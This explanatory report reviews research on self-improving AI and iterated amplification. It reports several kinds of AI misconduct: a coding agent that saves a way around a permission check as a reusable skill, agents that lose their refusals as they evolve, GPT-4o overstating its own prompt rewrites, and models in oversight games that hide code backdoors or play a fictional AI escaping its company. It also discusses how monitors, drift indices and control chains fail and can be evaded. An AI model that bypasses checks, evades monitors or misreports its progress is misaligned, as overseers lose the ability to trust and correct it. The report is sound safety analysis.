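*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version of self-rewarding that has no outside standard. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, so each round shifts probability towards the most likely answers. In the simplest case, each new probability is proportional to the square of the old one. If the model starts by giving one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the split becomes 69 to 31 after one round, 84 to 16 after two and 96 to 4 after three. This improves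 accuracy if the first answer is right and lowers it if the second is. Majority voting also favours the most common answer whether or not it is right, but self-rewarding trains the result into the weights each round.

A model's reports of its own progress can also be misleading. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own system prompt. The prompt's length stayed about the same, but roughly 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, even when nothing had gone wrong with the previous one. GPT-4o described version 50 as a "significant improvement" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation, but most of the changes replaced adjectives and section labels. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what retraining would do.

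### How soon the gains stop

In recent experiments, improvement stopped early. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learned to restructure mathematical proofs from its own filtered attempts. Its scores for length and modularity peaked in the third round and its scores for dependencies in the second, then levelled off or got worse. The paper attributes this to saturation, meaning that the model had already learned the most common and useful changes.

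*StudyBench* (2026) tested whether stalled self-improvement loops only needed more computing power. It ran five self-improvement methods on Qwen3-8B, three of which retrained the model, for 8 to 614 GPU-hours. All five ended in a noisy plateau or a decline. The highest plateau was 44.3% accuracy, and the method that used the most computing power did not reach it. The paper concludes that running the same loop for longer doesn't help and that further progress will need a different kind of loop.

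Loops that leave the weights unchanged can run for more rounds before they stall. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), three OpenAI models built up experience with maths problems over 50 rounds. On one competition set, the average gain was 16.7% in the first 20 rounds and 2.2% in the next 30.

In these studies, gains from retraining mostly ended within two to five rounds, and gains from stored experience slowed after about 20. These figures are not directly comparable, because a round can involve very different amounts of training. The retrained models were small and worked on fixed sets of tasks, so the studies don't show how long a larger model could keep improving with a growing supply of harder questions. None of the studies tested whether an overseer can split those harder questions successfully, which iterated amplification depends on.

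A model can also keep changing while its accuracy stays flat. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the variety of the models' outputs fell throughout, including in rounds where accuracy barely moved.

### Model collapse

Without a judge in the loop, performance can decline rather than level off. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose information about the original data, an effect known as model collapse. Chains of Bayesian learners lose information from their first teacher and drift towards a prior that they all share. Model collapse can happen without such a prior, because sampling error alone can cause it.

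To see why variety disappears, suppose that each model reproduces exactly the mix of answers in a sample of n answers from the previous model. Let D be the probability that two answers from a model differ. Any two answers from the new model trace back to that sample. With probability 1/n they trace back to the same answer, so they agree. Otherwise they trace back to two separate answers from the old model, which differ with probability D. On average, therefore,

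D′ = (1 − 1/n)D.

With 100 samples per round, 37% of the variety is left after 100 rounds. Rare answers can vanish much sooner. An answer that the model gives 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of being missing from a sample of 100, and if it is missing, no later model can learn it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls the end point total collapse, in which all the probability falls on a single token.

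Numerical estimates drift for the same reason. If each model estimates an average from n samples of the previous model's output, each round adds an independent error with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the data. After t rounds the error has variance tσ²/n. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly treats a model's parameters as a random walk, and finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

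The outcome depends on what else goes into the training data. The table compares four policies in this simple model, as an illustration not taken from any source. Each figure is the variance of the error relative to that of a first model trained on n real samples.

| Training data in each round | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n samples from the previous model | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
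| Samples from the previous model, with the number growing in proportion to the round | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| 90% from the previous model, 10% new real data | 1 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| All data so far, starting with the original real data | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Keeping all the data works best because the newest batch in round t is only one of t batches, so its error is weighted by 1/t and adds 1/t² to the variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The second policy trains on as much data in each round, but its error grows without limit because the original data are gone. The error would stay bounded under that policy only if the sample size grew faster than in proportion to the round number.

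*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. The paper warns that researchers use "model collapse" for at least four things: test error that grows without limit, convergence on one or a few outputs, convergence on a uniform distribution, and the amplification of errors introduced by earlier models. Here it means test error that grows without limit. Synthetic data can still do harm when the real data are kept. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which a model trained on the accumulated mixture ended up worse than one trained on real data alone. Similarly, the last policy in the table still ends with 64% more variance.

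These protections need real data, which in iterated amplification means the overseer's unaided answers, and the hardest questions have none. Keeping all past data also conflicts with the method's purpose, because if the fifth model can answer a question better than the second, the second model's answer is a mistake that should be replaced. Wolf and colleagues could safely reuse old ratings because the same gold judge had given all of them.

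For questions with verifiable answers, a checker can take the place of real data. It stops wrong answers from entering the next round, but it doesn't preserve variety. If two methods of solving a problem both pass, the mix of accepted methods still shifts by chance, and one will eventually disappear. Liu and colleagues' guarantees don't rule this out, because they concern the expected reward, which is the same for both methods. For a judgment about how much night buses matter, there may be neither a checker nor real data.

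### Does safety decline separately from skill?

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) survey the risks of AI systems that help improve themselves. They point out that model collapse is not necessarily a safety failure, since a system can lose abilities or variety without breaking any safety constraint. A system can also gain skill while losing its safeguards. They write that the question of how safety-relevant changes enter a system, survive later updates and reach its successors "remains insufficiently addressed".

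The running example is a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. If it does this once and keeps no record, the failure is local. If it completes the task, gets a high score and saves the workaround as a reusable skill, later versions may learn it as good practice. The damage then depends as much on what the evaluator rewards as on the original mistake.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several such loops. In one, Qwen models with 7 billion parameters trained for 200 steps on coding tasks they had generated themselves, and safety tests every ten steps showed a gradual decline. Other self-trained models also became less safe, although the data they had generated contained nothing openly harmful. One agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. A plausible reason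 is that the practice tasks reward completing what the prompt asks, and none of them rewards refusing. Some of these models were raw text predictors with little safety training, so the result may not hold to the same degree for a carefully trained assistant.

An agent can become less safe as it gains skill, even when its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder fix software bugs for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the three rounds, and 54.4% afterward with the stored strategies in its prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers measured only the start and the end, so we can't tell whether the loss of safety built up over the three rounds or happened all at once.

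A simulated customer-service agent did change suddenly. Its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because the researchers used only ten test questions at each check. A developer who stopped testing at round 50 would have missed the change.

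### When selection favours the worse answer

One of Shao and colleagues' experiments resembles reliability amplification. An automated search spent 20 rounds improving a coding agent's workflow, scoring each version on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow generated three independent solutions and combined them in a final step. With this workflow, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though the workflow looked harmless. The researchers found that the final step tended to choose the more detailed solution, which was often the more harmful one.

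A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, supports this explanation. If each attempt has an independent 36.3% chance of ending in refusal, all three will end in refusal 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. The workflow therefore behaved almost as if a single compliant attempt could override two refusals. With a majority vote, the agent would have refused about 30% of the time. Combining several answers makes a system safer only if safety is one of the criteria for choosing among them.

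Gong and colleagues propose measuring this effect by subtracting the average risk of all the candidates from the average risk of those the system selects. In their example, two candidates cause harm 10% and 30% of the time. Picking at random gives an average risk of 20%, so always picking the second adds 10 percentage points. Developers can calculate this only if they keep the rejected candidates, which they have little other reason to store in a self-training loop.

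Shao and colleagues also tried simple repairs. Telling the coding agent to treat its stored strategies as references, and to decide for itself, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's final step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Each repair reversed about a quarter of the earlier drop in refusals. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

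In the earlier model of drift and repair, the distance settles at e/r, so if each round repairs a quarter of the loss, the loss levels off at four times what one round adds. The coding agent's refusal rate fell 45 percentage points over three rounds, or 15 per round if the loss was even. If each round added 15 points of loss and repaired a quarter of the total, the rate would settle about 60 points below where it started, at roughly 40%.

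## How low must the failure rate of each step be, and can anyone verify it?

Developers who plan many rounds can work backwards from the total risk they will accept. Suppose they want at most a 1% chance that 20 rounds end in a system they shouldn't trust, and they count a round as failed if it passes on a harmful flaw that no later round repairs. If rounds fail independently with the same probability p, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, which stays within 1% only if p is at most about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If a round involves a million model calls and a single bad call can ruin it, the failure rate per call must be at most about one in two billion.

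### When rounds are not independent

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses training answers that a model assembles from several smaller predictions. The chance that at least one prediction is wrong is at least the largest individual error rate and at most the sum of the rates. The same limits apply to rounds of amplification. If each of 20 rounds fails 0.05% of the time, the total risk is 0.05% if the failures always occur together and 1% if they never do. If the rounds are independent, it is 0.995%, close to the maximum. If a single cause, such as a blind spot in the overseer, made all the rounds fail together, each round could fail 1% of the time and the total risk would still be 1%.

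Dependence between rounds does more damage when a flaw left by one round makes the next more likely to fail. Suppose the failure rate starts at 0.05% and rises by a fifth each round. By round 20 it is 1.6%, and the total risk over the 20 rounds is about 9%. A developer who measured only the first round and assumed a constant rate would have expected 1%.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a bound that covers this case for a related process, in which a weak model solves a problem one step at a time. The total error is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, whether or not the steps are independent, provided each rate holds in the situation the earlier steps actually led to. So for amplification, 0.05% per round is still the right limit, but the developer has to establish it for round 12 with the model round 11 produced, including any flaws nobody has noticed.

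### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They studied nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. They count iterated amplification among the methods that aim to do this.

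Each step is a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight. Both have Elo ratings, the scores that chess players use. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give even odds, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. Every model gets two ratings in each game, one as the Guard and one as the Houdini. Its general ability is its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

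Engels and colleagues assumed that a model's skill at a game stays flat until it is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once it plays as well as the game allows. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly fitted this pattern. They then ran four oversight games and measured how the ratings rose. The last column gives their estimate of the Guard's chance of success when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

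| Game | What the Guard must do | Ratings as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard rises, Houdini flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | Both rise, Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both rise, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Guard rises, Houdini flat | 9.4% |

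Debate's 51.7% is the highest score, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins.

Backdoor Code is the game closest to the hidden triggers that worry developers of iterated amplification. The Houdini had to add a flaw that passed the program's original tests, gave a wrong output on an input it chose, and escaped the Guard's notice. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were better at writing flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis.

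### When more steps help

The Guard can oversee a much stronger model directly or split the gap between them into n equal steps. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed.

Suppose that Guard and Houdini ratings both rise by one point for each point of general ability. Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and let a be the Guard's lead when the two players have equal general ability. The chance of success is then

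(1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400))^(−n).

The table applies this formula to three cases. The first uses an example from Engels and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

| Guard's lead at equal ability | Gap to cover | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 500 points | 15.1% | 18.4% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 points | 1,500 points | 5.3% | 65% | 89.8% | 92.9% |
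| −100 points | 400 points | 5.3% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.002% |

With a lead of 1,000 points, the Guard is nearly certain to win each small step, and nine steps turn a probable defeat into a probable success. In the last case, the Houdini is ahead at equal ability, so the Guard has less than an even chance at every step, however small, and each extra step lowers its chance of winning them all. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is also best when the players are exactly level. When the game strongly favours the Guard, the best step size approaches 400/ln 10, or about 174 points.

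In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guard gains more from general ability than the Houdini does, so the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but beyond that the Houdini has overtaken the Guard and one step is best.

These success rates are far below what the 20-round budget requires. To win 99.95% of the time, a Guard needs a lead of about 1,320 points at every step, and the general ratings of the tested models spanned only a few hundred. But the estimates apply to a Houdini that is trying to win. A newly distilled model may not be, in which case oversight can fail without causing harm. An overseer in iterated amplification also works with several copies of the previous model, while Engels and colleagues rated each model without such help.

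Engels and colleagues list other limits. They measured single steps and estimated the chains from those measurements, but failures in real oversight might depend on one another in ways that "could compound or attenuate errors". They instructed the Houdinis to deceive, though training models to behave adversarially would have been more realistic. The chain estimates also assume that future models will follow the fitted lines and that no player's skill levels off. Changes to the rules can affect the results too, and on one of four Debate datasets neither player's rating changed much with ability.

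### The half-life of control

A developer may need to repeat the whole process for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues consider the case in which one failure would mean permanent loss of control. If each run fails with probability p and runs take place at intervals of τ, the chance of still being in control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). The control half-life, after which that chance has fallen to one half, is

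t½ = τ · ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

A process that meets the 1% budget has a half-life of 69 runs, which is 69 years if developers run it annually and less than six years if they run it monthly. At Debate's estimated failure rate of 48.3%, the half-life is barely more than one run.

The formula treats runs as independent and p as constant. More capable systems would probably be harder to oversee, so p would rise and the half-life would shorten. If p stays at 0.1% per monthly run, the half-life is about 58 years, but if it starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the chance of having lost control reaches 50% within six years.

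### Chains of models in practice

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) describes OpenAI experiments in which strong models learned from a weaker model's labels. Some of the experiments used a chain of increasingly large models, each labeling new data for the next. For chess puzzles, the chain had two intermediate models before the largest. When the weak model taught the student directly, accuracy stopped improving as the student got larger, but with the chain it kept rising.

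The chain gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues measured how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels the student recovered. They suggest that smaller steps helped in chess because this share fell as the student became larger relative to its teacher. In the other tasks the share stayed level or rose, so smaller steps had less to improve. Reward modelling is the task most like judging answers, and a directly trained student usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on it. Burns and colleagues left open whether longer chains would end in model collapse.

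Later studies examined single links of such a chain more closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and finds that the weak teacher and the training objective are the main limits. It also advises against training the student for too long, because the student starts to fit the teacher's mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its mathematical framework, a student trained on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answers however much data it gets. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models.

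Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that when conditions change between training and use, a strong model often does worse than its weak teachers. Iterated amplification deliberately creates such a shift in every round, because its questions keep getting harder. The paper's remedy learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, and it gave more weight to the accurate ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead estimates, before training begins, which of a weak teacher's labels to trust.

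### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a developer tests a model on n random questions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A clean test of 10⁸ questions, the number Christiano felt fairly safe relying on, puts the rate below about 3 in 10⁸. At that rate, a million calls would still have a 3% chance of at least one failure.

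The 20-round budget allows only one failure in two billion calls. To verify that rate, a developer would need to test the model on about six billion questions without a failure. A computer can ask that many, but someone has to judge the answers, which would take about 25,000 person-years at 30 seconds each. The next round produces a different model, so the developer would have to repeat the test. Testing whole rounds is no easier, since showing that the failure rate is below 0.05% per round requires about 6,000 rounds without a failure.

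Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the usual ways of showing that flight software is safe enough. Regulators and engineers wanted failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. A system that fails once in 10⁹ ten-hour missions runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

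Developers usually fix a program each time it fails, and might hope to predict its final reliability from how quickly failures become rarer. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after five fixes. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach the target for a program that handles one input a minute. Finding the last bug would take 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than normal use. Butler and Finelli called that speed optimistic, because testers also have to determine whether each answer is right.

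Majority voting among versions of a program can lower the failure rate, but how much depends on whether the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, the vote fails about once in 300 billion runs, which at one run per second is a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failures are linked, the hourly probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 1%.

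Testing can't settle which is the case. For the system to meet a target of 10⁻⁹, each pair of versions must fail together less often than that, and showing this requires the same impossibly long test. Butler and Finelli add that separate programming teams do not guarantee separate mistakes. Independence is even harder to assume for copies of one language model, because measurements show that their mistakes overlap heavily.

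### Pairing the model with a simple check

Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. The system has two channels, and either one can make it safe. Channel A is complex and certain to have some faults. Channel B is so simple that it may have none that could ever cause a critical failure, which they call being "possibly perfect". Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The probability that the whole system fails on a random demand is then at most

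p_A × p_B.

This step isn't valid for two ordinary channels. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair usually fails more often than once in a million, because some demands are hard for both. But whether B is perfect doesn't vary with the demand, so once p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on a random demand gives no information about whether B is perfect.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary protection system ran about 100,000 lines of software, which nobody would claim were perfect, and it had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. If assessors had put the chance of a design fault in the secondary system at 1%, the bound for the pair would have been one failure in 100,000 demands.

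Dependence returns when assessors are unsure of p_A and p_B. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developers were careful, so that p_A is 0.01% and p_B is 0.1%, or careless, so that p_A is 0.19% and p_B is 1.9%. In this invented example, p_A averages 0.1% and p_B averages 1%, and the product of those averages is one in 100,000. The average of the two products is nearly twice as high, because the same carelessness would affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, assessors can still calculate a cautious bound from three estimates.

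In iterated amplification, the model could serve as channel A and a short program as channel B. The program might block any action that isn't on an approved list, or reject any transit plan without an hourly night bus. If there is a 1% chance that the program has a fault, the chance that a forbidden action ever gets through is at most 1%, because a fault-free program never lets one through. This limit holds however many calls the system makes, even if an attacker chooses the inputs.

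A language model could not replace the program, because nobody could plausibly claim that the model never fails. Like any written rule, the program can't judge whether a plan treats night riders fairly, and a very strict program will block harmless plans. The program must also stay outside the training loop, or a later round could change it.

### Looking for drift between rounds

If developers can't prove that a model's failure rate is low, they can still look for signs that it is changing. Hubinger has proposed inspecting models at successive points in training. Suppose training needs at least r steps to build an attack on the overseer. An overseer assisted by the model from step i can then examine the models from the next r − 1 steps for an attack still under construction. If she finds one, the developers return to a point before it started and retrain. The model that helps her isn't part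 of the attack because it predates it.

Hubinger suggests a binary search to save work. If the overseer checks the middle model and keeps halving the range that contains the failure, she needs about ten inspections to find where oversight stopped working in a series of 1,000 models. This works only if every model after the first unacceptable one is also unacceptable.

A critic asked how the overseer could be sure of recognizing every kind of attack without rejecting many harmless models. Hubinger called this the hard part and "a very open question". He hoped the overseer could reject any model whose reasoning she couldn't follow, so she wouldn't need a complete list of attacks. Her inspection method must also have no weakness that training can easily reach, or a bad model could convince her that it was acceptable.

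They also disagreed about how smoothly models change. Hubinger's proposal requires that there always be an earlier model that can oversee the current one when amplified. He thought it would be fairly surprising if future training methods broke this pattern. The critic answered that people sometimes see where a gradual process is heading and jump straight to the end, and that a training method could make a similar jump. Even if models change smoothly, the proposal is aimed at attacks and might miss value drift, which might have no recognizable beginning, since each model could look acceptable compared with the one before.

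Comparing every model with one trusted early version, as in the debate over the corrigibility basin, prevents small changes from going unnoticed in this way, but the gap in ability between the trusted version and the newest model grows with every round. In the first case of the earlier table, the Guard leads by 200 points at equal ability. It beats a Houdini 100 points above it in general ability 64% of the time, but one 500 points above it only 15% of the time. An early model is also a poor standard if the overseer has since improved her views for good reasons.

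Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, automate the comparison with a Goal Drift Index, which measures how far a system's answers have moved from those of its initial version. It is a weighted sum of four quantities:

- **Meaning (38%):** the distance between numerical representations of the two answers.
- **Distribution (29%):** how far the overall spread of recent answers has shifted.
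- **Structure (21%):** changes in length, lists, code blocks and other formatting.
- **Vocabulary (12%):** differences in how often words appear.

The researchers set the weights using human judgments of drift in a small calibration run. They tested the index on 189 tasks, 63 each from standard sets of programming problems, school maths and questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen3-8B revised its work on each task for up to 20 cycles. The system stopped early if it broke all its written constraints, if the index passed its threshold of 0.44, or if progress ended. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in maths, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in each area. The system never broke a constraint in programming or maths, but did so 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, mostly by making things up.

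Each "improvement" was a new prompt built from feedback on the last answer. The model's weights never changed, so the experiment doesn't test drift through distillation. It also had no comparison run without the safeguards. Sahoo and colleagues only suggest that such a run would probably have drifted more.

The index measures change, whether good or bad, so it rises even when a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one. It hardly moves if a transit model gives night riders slightly less weight but keeps its usual wording and layout. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't detect a fault already present in the initial model, and that a system designed to evade it might succeed.

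The mathematical bounds rest on strong assumptions. One calculation treats changes in quality from cycle to cycle as independent and drawn from the same bell curve. If each cycle has a 60% chance of improving the system, the chance of ten improvements in a row is 0.6%. Another result is that drift settles at a fixed level if a constant L, which links changes in quality to changes in drift, is below 1.

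The main bound assumes that the drift index changes by at most L times the change in quality in any cycle, so a system whose quality score stays level can't drift at all. Wu and colleagues' self-trained models showed something close to drift at level quality, since their answers kept losing variety in rounds where accuracy barely moved.

Sahoo and colleagues also claim that if quality fluctuates without improving on average, expected drift grows only with the square root of the number of cycles. Their bound doesn't support this, because it adds up the sizes of the changes, so rises and falls don't cancel. If the changes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, 100 cycles add about 80σ to the sum, compared with 10σ under square-root growth.
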